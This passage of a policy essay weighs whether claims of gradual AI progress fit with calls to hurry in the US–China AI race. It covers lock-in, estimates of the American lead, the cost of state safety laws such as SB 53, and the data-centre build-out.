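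Their policies match the administration's even less. They want governments to prepare for shocks so that harm is less likely and less severe, an approach they call resilience. It includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they think would help whatever AI turns out to be. The state bills on frontier models contained several of these measures, and the moratorium Sacks supported would have blocked them.

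Narayanan and Kapoor do oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences to build models, bans on models that anyone may download, and export controls on chips. They argue that the knowledge needed to build a capable model is already widespread, and that if everyone depended on a few companies' models, one flaw could harm them all. Sacks could agree with much of this. But Narayanan and Kapoor also call regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff". For example, an American law of 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped people to trust online commerce. The number of registered drones also rose rapidly after aviation regulators wrote clear rules for them in 2016.

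A review in Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. So it does not support the part of the moratorium that covered those laws.

A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of the economy but not their confidence about danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they conceded that they had never relied on slow diffusion to limit misuse, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". This matters a great deal for safety rules, since a criminal with a capable model can start the same day, even if companies need years to redesign their work around AI.

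They still preferred resilience to restrictions on what companies may release. They wanted help for hospitals, schools and power grids that cannot defend themselves against cyberattacks, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They also listed transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides of the argument accept, and complained that Washington had done nothing concrete about them. But they could no longer take reassurance from the slow spread of earlier technologies, because the forty years electricity took to change factories are not evidence of how long it takes to misuse a chatbot.

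### A marathon of adoption

The defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn based a China strategy on a similar forecast in their Foreign Affairs essay *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (September 2025). They thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, and pointed out that researchers disagreed about where the supposed finish line was. They wanted America to treat the contest "like a marathon, not a sprint".

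Like Alexander, they pointed to electricity and cars. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, and Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later. Nicolaus Otto built his combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but the most prominent early carmaker was Ford, an American company that succeeded because of how it made cars rather than because of its engines.

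Horowitz and Kahn concluded that Washington should worry less about inventing AGI and more about using the AI that already exists. They recommended training for civil servants, new computing and data systems for government, and more support for university researchers. They cited estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results and that 88% of pilot projects never reach production. They thought private companies would find AI less risky to try if the government showed that it could work in a large bureaucracy. They also warned that China was already putting robots to work faster.

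The essay's description of leading models as still reasoning shallowly, much as they did in 2022, is hard to reconcile with the tasks METR has since found they can do. Its advice has held up better, because a stronger model is also more useful to a country that knows how to use it.

The idea that adoption can change the ranking of nations owes a lot to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compared two explanations of how industrial revolutions shift power. In the first, a country dominates a new industry and collects the profits before anyone catches up. In the second, which Ding prefers, a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy over several decades. This takes many competent engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors. Schneider and Mittelsteadt similarly argue in *The Key To Winning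 The Global AI Race* that the nations that spread new technologies best have grown faster than those that merely invented them first.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told much the same history in written testimony for a May 2025 hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, published in *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Britain led the first industrial revolution with ironworking. America overtook it in the second by using electricity and machine tools more broadly than any other country. Smith thought the countries that trained their people fastest did best.

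This answers Alexander's argument. As he said, every developed country got electricity, but some benefited from it much more than others, and the difference built up over decades. The same point answers the charge against Sacks that nobody can win a race over an ordinary technology.

An important but ordinary technology does not give anyone a reason to hurry. Suppose that being better at using AI adds half a percentage point a year to a country's growth for thirty years. Its economy ends up about 16% larger than it would have been, which could matter a great deal between rivals. Now suppose that a safety rule delays all of this by half a month. The country loses half a month of its extra growth, or about 0.02% of national income. Even that estimate is too high, because a rule that holds up one new model does not stop anyone from using the old ones.

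### The lesson of Huawei

A short delay could cost more in the market-share race, but only if lock-in keeps America from winning back the customers it loses.

Smith gave the best-known example of lock-in at the same hearing. He said the most important factor in the race was whose technology the rest of the world adopted, because 78% of people live outside the United States and China. He expected network effects to decide the outcome, as they usually do in technology markets. He said the lesson of Huawei and 5G mobile networks was that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant". Two days after GPT-5's release, Milmo and Kerr used his remarks in a Guardian article, *‘It’s missing something’*, to show that the contest would continue whether or not superintelligence was feasible.

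Smith's written testimony explained the comparison. American and European companies such as Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia had built the early telecoms equipment and set international standards. Huawei then invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and its products became the backbone of many countries' networks, especially in the developing world. By 2020 the first Trump administration was struggling with the security consequences. Smith warned that China was starting to offer poorer countries subsidised chips and help with data centres. A country that standardised on a Chinese platform would probably keep relying on it.

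Democrats used the comparison too. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, warned of "another Huawei", with America again urging other countries to tear out a system they had already installed.

But Huawei entered the telecommunications market after Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia and took their customers by charging less, so the history does not show that the first mover wins. It does show that installed equipment is hard to remove once a network depends on it. If AI is like telecommunications, America should worry less about being half a month late and more about being undercut on price. On Alexander's estimate of their cost, safety rules are a small part of what makes American AI expensive.

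Smith also had a commercial interest in the comparison. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and in the same testimony he asked the government to remove limits on how many chips the company could ship to many of them. He could still be right about networks, but AI models are not much like radio masts.

### Whether AI customers stay put

Most of the evidence on models suggests that customers switch easily. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), a paper for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, cites data from Cursor, a popular coding tool that lets users choose between models. The most used model on Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. He also reports that several Chinese models released early in 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. In April 2026, four of the six most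 used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, were Chinese.

These figures probably exaggerate how readily customers in general switch models. People use Cursor and OpenRouter partly because these services make switching easy, so their customers are the ones most likely to switch. A bank that has spent a year getting a model approved by its lawyers and connected to its records will be slower to change, and it won't appear in either set of data. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, also wants America to narrow its export controls and cooperate more with Beijing, and the figures suit his case.

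Developers have less power over users when anyone can download their models. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models that other people have built from them. Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and presented it as its own. If a company runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba cannot cut it off or easily charge it more. Even if the company keeps using Qwen for years, Alibaba has far less power over it than Huawei has over a country whose phone network it maintains.

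Kimi K3 then made the price problem worse. According to *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, the best American models still led on broader measures, but Kimi K3 roughly matched the model that had been Anthropic's best until the month before. A customer willing to be about a month behind could pay less. Aaron Rosenberg, an investor who used to run strategy at Google DeepMind, had told Milmo and Kerr a year earlier that "as soon as an innovation emerges, everyone else is quick to adopt it".

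Lock-in is more plausible in the lower layers of the American AI stack. A data centre costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner cannot replace the chips every month. Graylin says that most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, although Chinese developers have begun adapting their models to domestic chips. Sacks therefore had a better case for counting compute than Krishnan had for counting tokens. But safety rules do not require Nvidia to test anything before it ships a chip to Indonesia, so they barely affect the layer where lock-in is most likely.

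The slow adoption on which this defence relies can make lock-in last longer, but it also means that few customers are choosing a supplier at any one time. A hospital that needs five years to fit AI into its work will not want to do so twice, so its first supplier may keep it as a customer for a long time. If the world's buyers made their lasting choices evenly over twenty years, only about 0.2% of them would choose in any half month. America would lose that much of the market only if all of them chose China because of the delay, and most would not.

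The loss could be larger if many buyers chose at once, such as when a group of governments is about to sign contracts for a shared system. Lisa Su of AMD told the Senate Commerce Committee that countries eager for AI would take Chinese products if American ones were hard to get. She was talking about export limits, which can keep a product out of a country for years. A two-week wait for a new model is a much weaker reason to change supplier.

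### What the defence achieves in numbers

In the earlier illustration with g, America lost more from the half-month delay when progress was faster. That might not hold in a pure market-share race, because losing a customer does the same harm however good the next model is. Suppose the loss from the delay is fixed at 6, in the same invented units.

| Pace, g | Cost to market share | Harm prevented, 4g² | Better choice |
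|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | No rule, by a margin of 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | The rule, by a margin of 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 36 | The rule, by a margin of 30 |

At the slow pace, an official can now say that the race is urgent and the rule is a mistake using a single value of g, and so without mixing two speeds. This success is modest because the margin is only 2, and a cost of 6 is a generous estimate if customers switch as easily as Cursor's users do.

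The case against the rule fails if g = 3, so the defence works only for someone highly confident that progress will stay slow. If g is 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the rule prevents expected harm of 4 + 32p, which exceeds 6 when p is above 1 in 16, or about 6%. So even an official who thinks slow progress is 90% likely should accept the rule.

A defender could appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that harm comes from the use of AI and not from its development. If use spreads at its own pace whatever happens at the frontier, the harm prevented might stay at 4 for every value of g, and opposing the rule would be right at every speed. The defence would then no longer depend on the forecast, but it would conflict with what Kapoor and Narayanan say about attackers. If only half of the harm comes from misuse that grows with the pace of progress, the rule prevents 2 + 2g². That is still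 4 when progress is slow (g = 1), but 20 when g is 3, against a cost of 6. The state bills on frontier models were mainly about misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this kind of arithmetic. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe are personal guesses that vary too widely to base policy on. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. An official who opposes every safety rule because progress will be slow would struggle to meet that test, since the policy fails if progress is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of robust measures includes transparency and incident reporting.

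### Rules and trust

In the illustration, a safety rule counts only as a delay. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (December 2025), Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that rules could also win customers, because China can compel its people to use AI but America has to persuade them. She cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products did more good than harm, and in which 81% of respondents said that laws on responsible AI use would make them more willing to trust it. Census data showed that only about 10% of American businesses had adopted AI, though by December 2026 Fortune was reporting a Census figure of a quarter. Dorsey wanted Congress to pass federal standards first and override conflicting state laws only afterwards.

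If she is right, a rule can speed up the adoption race, and the defence becomes an argument for regulation. Her evidence is only suggestive. People who tell pollsters they would trust AI more under a law may not use it more once the law exists. The gap between China and America could have many causes besides regulation, including how freely people in China answer surveys. She also wrote that generative AI had raised workers' productivity by 66%, which cannot be true of the whole workforce. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate of less than one percentage point.

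The harms she described were chatbots encouraging self-harm or generating sexual content for minors. Parents might well trust AI more if the law dealt with these harms, but it is less obvious that a small business would buy more AI because a developer had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Her argument supports consumer protection better than it supports safety rules.

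Foreign buyers may care more about security. Smith told the Senate Commerce Committee that countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it". Governments turned against Huawei because they feared what its equipment might do. Publishing test results and incident reports could help an American company answer that kind of fear. But Smith also meant trust that America would not suddenly cut off supplies, and safety rules cannot provide that. Graylin adds that China regulates its AI industry heavily, and thinks sensible rules on safety and privacy would not slow America down.

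Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, was the clearest champion of the opposite view, that almost any rule slows sales. He warned that even "the supposedly benign kind" of regulation could choke innovation and adoption. His evidence was Europe, whose economy was about the same size as America's in 1993 and is now much smaller. But he attributed America's lead to shale gas and oil as well as technology, and the gap is not evidence about the effect of a duty to publish a safety plan. He also described SB 1047 as "overwhelmingly defeated", though California's legislature had passed it.

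According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, the industry's witnesses urged a hands-off approach, a notable change for Sam Altman. Altman said that European-style approval before release would be "disastrous", but when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the industry could regulate itself, he answered no and said that "some policy is good". Smith's warning was also about approval requirements, including those imposed by states.

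The worry about lost sales is most reasonable when a model needs a regulator's approval. A regulator with a backlog could delay a model for months, and the company would not know in advance how long the delay would last. Requirements to publish a safety plan or report an incident cause very little delay. A company that loses a fortnight's sales to a rival can win the customers back with its next model if they switch easily. Customers who commit for years have good reason to ask how a model was tested before they sign.

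## Second defence: a close contest in which every month counts

Comparing AI to electricity gives officials a reason to compete with China but hardly a reason to hurry, which the second defence provides. In August 2025 Sacks observed that the leading models performed at similar levels and that no company was pulling away. If several American companies are level because they use similar methods, a Chinese company using the same methods is probably close behind. The similarity that makes runaway AI look unlikely therefore also makes the American lead look small, and a country can lose a small lead by moving slowly.

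Someone who argues this way can be calm about take-off and anxious about China for the same reason. Of the three claims about pace, they need only the claim that no rapid take-off is under way, not that gains have shrunk or that AGI is far off. Fast progress strengthens the argument because it makes each month of lead worth more. At METR's long-run doubling time for task length, a three-month lead meant handling tasks about 35% longer. At the pace of November 2026, roughly a doubling every 3.6 months, it means handling tasks about 78% longer.

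This defence starts from a fair observation, because the leading models were still close together in the autumn of 2026, after a year of rapid gains. On 23 October, the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Willison (2026) listed scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, Kimi had 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. On the research group Epoch AI's index, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

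### Estimates of the American lead

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sacks put the US lead over China at three to six months. In June 2026, after leaving the White House, he told the television host Larry Kudlow, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he was arguing against "an FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A week earlier, Trump had signed an order inviting companies to voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government before release.

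On these figures the lead had grown by about three months in a year and a half. In that time California had passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety policies. The law probably had nothing to do with the gain, but the figures do not fit the claim that safety rules shrink the lead. Sacks drew the same lesson from both figures, so it is hard to say how long the lead would have to be for him to think America could spare a month.

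Nobody can observe the lead directly, so researchers estimate it by asking how long ago American companies had a model as good as today's best Chinese one. The answer depends on what counts as equally good. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), has published an estimate, as has its British counterpart, UK AISI, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Other estimates come from Epoch AI, its researcher Barry (in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and the machine-learning writer Raschka (in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

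| Estimate | Models tested | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

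Only CAISI compared China with America directly. The others compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in because the strongest open-weight models have been Chinese. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

CAISI borrowed its method from exam marking. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

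p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This puts all the models on one scale, on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek's model was closest to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

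DeepSeek's own choice of tests put its model only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but both were too near the top mark for the test to show a large difference. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's longer estimate is more believable because it settled on its tests before it saw the results, and a company cannot train its model for a test it has never seen. DeepSeek's technical paper gave a larger gap of three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

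Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the first time a public closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model became available for download. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. By 3 December he put the gap at 93 days, but only because another 29 days had passed.

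A lead measured this way drops whenever a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one, so quoting the gap on launch day gives its lowest value. The gap also depends on which date counts as the launch. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service 12 days before they could download it, and using the earlier date makes the gap 52 days. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figure for R1 was 130 days, or a little over four months, which agrees with what Sacks said at the time.

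The gap in hacking has usually been longer. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated networks. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models four months older on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched a model nearly seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the big jumps Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

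Kimi K3 did not match them. In a joint test by the two governments' institutes in July, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A week earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had described policymakers as reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. They may have been too reassured, but the headline overstated how far China had caught up.

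Taken together, the estimates suggest that China was three to eight months behind during 2026. Sacks's figures are within or close to that range, so he was right that the contest is close, though it may not stay that way. CFR suggests that the gap could be widening because American companies are using AI to develop their next models faster. If that continues for long enough, both halves of this defence will fail, because there will be a runaway leader and the lead will no longer be thin.

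### What safety rules cost

A close contest is an argument against safety rules only if the rules use up the lead. In a November 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much of the lead they would use up. He compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Dean Ball, and found that they would require much the same things of the largest companies: published safety policies, whistleblower protection, and tests for the most dangerous abilities.

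Alexander based his estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do this kind of testing. He put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company, which pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the testing would add about 0.1%. People who had worked at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added about 1% more for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and chips that report their location.

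The estimate is rough because it depends on a forecast of GPT-6's cost and on the guesses of a few insiders. The percentage would also be ten times higher for a company that spent $2.5 billion on a model. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a lot to matter.

Alexander thought that America's tenfold advantage in compute gave it a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of that advantage adds the same number of months to the lead, a 2% rise in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days.

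More recent figures make the loss smaller still. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that advantage gives the United States a lead of only the three to eight months that researchers have measured, a 2% loss of computing power shortens that lead by between one and two and a half days.

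Alexander also considered whether he was wrong by a factor of ten. By his figures, a rule that added 10% to the cost of a model would set America back between two weeks and a month. Ten such rules would multiply the cost by about 2.6 and set America back five to ten months, which is probably its whole lead. He agreed that this many rules could change the outcome of a close race. He worried more about laws like Colorado's because he expected China to compete hardest on applying AI, and Colorado's law puts duties on every school, hospital and business that uses AI to make decisions.

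Rohit Krishnan replied on Strange Loop Canon that the 1–2% figure holds only if a company can keep compliance work separate from everything else, which he thought no organisation could do. In the comments, Alexander responded that he had already multiplied the cost of testing by ten to allow for this kind of friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan answered that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, whereas he saw it as "a structural limit on velocity". He accepted 1–2% as the extra cost, but not as the loss of speed.

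Krishnan's distinction matters because lost speed accumulates. Suppose America is six months ahead of China and the two would otherwise advance equally fast. If rules slowed American research by 1%, the lead would shrink by less than four days a year and last about fifty years. A 10% slowdown would shrink it by more than five weeks a year, and it would last about five years.

Neither man had good evidence for a particular number. Krishnan thought compliance work would put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire. A commenter who knew many such researchers replied that most wanted to build AGI responsibly and were generally happy to do the testing, which is close to ordinary research. The commenter also said that the leading companies, except perhaps xAI, already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, including testing with governments before release.

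If that is right, the companies built the current lead while already facing most of the friction, and a law would add little more. It would also add less safety than Alexander hoped, although it would bind any company that was lagging and stop the others from dropping the tests when they became inconvenient.

### Whether hurrying preserves a thin lead

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, also starts from the premise that the contest is close, but he concludes that hurrying is pointless. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that winning makes a country safer on balance.

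Abiri argues against a lasting lead by citing a ranking of chatbots by their users, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese ones $9.3 billion. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, the open release of many models, and the movement of researchers between companies and countries. He concludes that actors who skip safety rules accept permanent risks for temporary benefits.

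Gaps in percentages can mislead, though, because they do not measure how many months the follower needs to catch up. More than a year after the gap on that ranking had almost closed, CAISI still put China eight months behind.

A defender of hurrying can also answer that a temporary lead can be worth having, as in the military race. America could stay four months ahead for decades by continuing to advance. On this view every month does count, because a pause would shorten the lead.

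But whether a pause shortens the lead depends on why the models are so close together. If Chinese companies would make the same discoveries on their own, an American delay of half a month shortens the lead by half a month. If they are learning from American releases, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a delayed release delays them too, and the lead stays about the same. The measured lead is well short of the one to two years that Alexander expected from America's chips, so Chinese companies are probably getting some help from copying. The more they rely on it, the less a short delay would shorten the lead.

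Rules can also make copying harder. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and he thinks it is too early to say whether safety rules would slow America down or speed it up relative to China. The reporting requirement is only suggestive evidence, since a company can report weak security without improving it.

Abiri's case that rules need not slow anyone down is weaker than his case against a lasting lead, because most of it comes from other industries. He cites a British scheme that lets financial firms test new products under supervision and that cut their approval times by 40%. But regulators chose the firms, which may have been better than average to begin with. He also presents a survey of investors as evidence about AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets. He concedes that badly designed rules cause harm,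 citing America's Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most.

Abiri's example from medicine supports Sacks's argument more than his own. He reports that the FDA's median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. This shows that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but even the faster review takes longer than the entire lead Sacks claimed for America. If AI models had to wait ten months for approval, Chinese companies could offer customers an equal model before the American one went on sale. The American developer and the Pentagon might still use the American model in the meantime, which would limit the military damage but not the commercial damage.

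China has made its own companies wait as well. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for AI services offered to the public, and one of these delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months, according to an account Abiri cites. Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later got through the process within weeks. So Sacks was right to fear a long approval process, but in January 2025 he wrongly suggested that China imposed nothing similar on its companies. Neither SB 53 nor the other bills whose costs Alexander estimated would have created an FDA for AI.

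### Keeping a lead as insurance

Losing a few days matters most in a threshold race, where the winner takes everything. Suppose that America's lead when someone reaches the threshold is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight months. A delay of half a month would then change the winner one time in 16, and a delay of six days one time in 40. With stakes that high, even one in 40 is a serious risk. But the stakes are that high only if AI takes off rapidly, which the officials of 2025 thought was not happening.

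An official can reply that progress will probably be gradual, but that they might be wrong, and that if it turns out to be fast the lead will be extremely valuable, so America should keep it just in case. This is as consistent as insuring a house that will probably not burn down. The official assigns a probability to each pace of progress and uses the same probabilities for everything.

Safety rules are insurance against fast progress too. In the earlier illustration, where g is the pace of progress, a half-month delay means a loss of 5g and the rule prevents harm worth 4g². Suppose there is an 80% chance that g is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 3. The expected loss from the delay is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, and the expected benefit of the rule is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 36 = 10.4. Someone who cares about the unlikely fast case should want the rule, because that case adds more to the harm prevented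 than to the race stakes.

This result depends on how much harm the rule prevents. If it prevents harm worth only g², the expected benefit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, well below the cost of 7, and the insurance argument favours having no rule. Greater confidence in fast progress would not change this, because at g = 3 the rule prevents harm worth 9 at a cost of 15. With these probabilities, the rule has to prevent harm worth about 2.7g² for its expected benefit to match its cost.

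Alexander and Krishnan disagreed about this point. Alexander granted that in most possible futures regulation would do nothing or a little harm, but he thought that in some it would save people from extinction or something nearly as bad. He called giving that up for a 1–2% speed-up "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan accepted that the comparison fit some futures, but doubted that the proposed rules would do much to prevent the catastrophe. He was asking, in effect, whether the harm prevented was 4g² or g². The size of the danger does not answer that, because a duty to publish a safety policy might prevent very little harm even in a very dangerous world.

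How much good a rule has to do also depends on how long it delays a company. If three days cost a fifth as much as half a month, and longer delays cost proportionately more, the same probabilities give these results:

| Delay | Cost at pace g | Expected cost | Rule that prevents 4g² (expected benefit 10.4) | Rule that prevents g² (expected benefit 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | g | 1.4 | Worth having | Worth having |
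| 6 days | 2g | 2.8 | Worth having | Just short |
| Half a month | 5g | 7 | Worth having | Not worth having |
| 10 months | 100g | 140 | Not worth having | Not worth having |

With the delays that Alexander's estimate implies, even the feeble rule prevents almost as much harm as its delay causes. A ten-month approval process would be worth having only if it prevented more than 13 times as much harm as the better rule. It might prevent far more harm than a duty to publish documents, but its supporters would have to show that.

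A thin lead affects the calculation by making delay more damaging. If losing half a month did 50% more damage than the illustration assumes, its expected cost would be 10.5, and the better rule would narrowly stop being worth having. Officials could argue this, but they would have to explain why half a month matters so much more to a leader who is six months ahead than to one who is two years ahead. It plainly does in a threshold race, but that is much less clear in a contest for sales or growth.

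A thin lead is also a reason to test models sooner. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders can fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart and colleagues report. Sacks himself described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon" in the interview where he said every month counts. American rules cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a model like it, but if American companies have to test their models for such abilities and report what they find, banks and hospitals will get a few months' warning of what criminals will soon be able to download.

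## What the data-centre, chip-export and state-law policies assume

The two defences show what an official could consistently believe. The administration's policies are better evidence of what it did believe, because a policy that makes sense under one view of AI can be pointless under another. On one view, progress is slow and AI is an ordinary technology, so other countries catch up whoever leads. On a second, progress is slow but lock-in lets whoever sells first keep the customers. On a third, progress is fast and the country ahead at the critical moment stays ahead.

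### Data centres

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected them to spend 75% more in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That would be over $700 billion in one year, more than the $500 billion that Stargate's backers hoped to invest in total. Much of the money buys chips, memory, networks and cooling for AI data centres, though not all of it goes on AI.

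Private companies are paying for the data centres, and Washington mainly contributes permission and electricity. Trump signed an order on data-centre permits in July 2025. That December, at the signing of an order on state AI laws, he said that the companies were building their own power plants and that the government was getting them "rapid approvals". At the same event, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, predicted that communities near data centres would soon pay the same for electricity as other communities, or less. Rev's *AI Executive Order* is a full transcript of the signing.

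Faster permits are consistent with all three views. If demand for AI disappoints, the companies' investors lose most of the money, and an official can let them take that risk without forecasting anything. Axios reported that Sacks summed up his approach as "let them cook".

The size and speed of the building are harder to reconcile with slow progress. How much harder depends on what the computers are for.

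Companies use compute in two ways. Training a new model is a one-off cost, which is the same whether a million people use the finished model or nobody does. Serving customers costs a little for every answer, so the total grows with use. If a company spends T units of compute a year on training, and answers N questions at c units each, it needs

T + N × c

units a year. Spending T is worthwhile only if the new model is better enough than the old one that customers will pay for the difference. Spending N × c is worthwhile as long as customers want answers, and a company could go on earning money that way even if models never improved again.

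If AI progress stopped, a company that uses 40 units of computing power for training and 60 for serving customers could move all 100 to serving, because the same chips can do both jobs. Demand would have to rise by two-thirds to keep the chips busy, which a growing business might manage within a year. A company that used 80 units for training and 20 for serving would need five times as much demand, and much of its construction would probably turn out to be a mistake.

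The two uses have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model answers an enormous number of practice questions, so this training uses compute in much the same way as serving customers. AI companies also run their own models to do research, which is a form of serving but is worthwhile only if it leads to better models. The total that ABC News reports covers every use, so it doesn't show how much of the build-out depends on rapid progress.

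Even if data centres are built to serve customers, spending $700 billion in one year makes sense only if either AI use or capability is about to grow fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to take decades to reorganise their work around AI, but the chips in a data centre fall behind newer ones within a few years. A company that believed their forecast would build gradually, as customers arrived. ABC News reports that chip and memory manufacturers have struggled to keep up with demand, but the orders come largely from the companies building the data centres. The shortage is therefore better evidence of what those companies expect than of what their customers will pay.

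An official who thinks progress is gradual can let companies make this bet, but should be wary of relying on it. Trump and Bessent relied on it heavily. Bessent said AI would be the "single biggest source of economic growth", and Trump said it could be 50% or 60% of the economy for a time. Even $700 billion is only a little over 2% of a roughly $30 trillion economy.

It is also doubtful that the companies are building to compete with China. The United States already has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. In August 2025 Sacks described five American companies at the frontier that kept overtaking one another. A company in that position has to keep building or fall behind the other four. The build-out would probably look much the same if DeepSeek did not exist. It may still help America against China, but that contest better explains why officials welcome the spending than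 why the companies are doing it.

Some critics think the bet will fail. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, an article for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, predicts an AI crisis caused by people overestimating the technology. It criticises even politicians who distrust the industry for accepting its story of imminent transformation, and gives Senator Bernie Sanders as an example. Sanders believes AI could replace tens of millions of workers and wants a moratorium on building data centres. His position is at least consistent, since he wants to slow down a technology he thinks is powerful.

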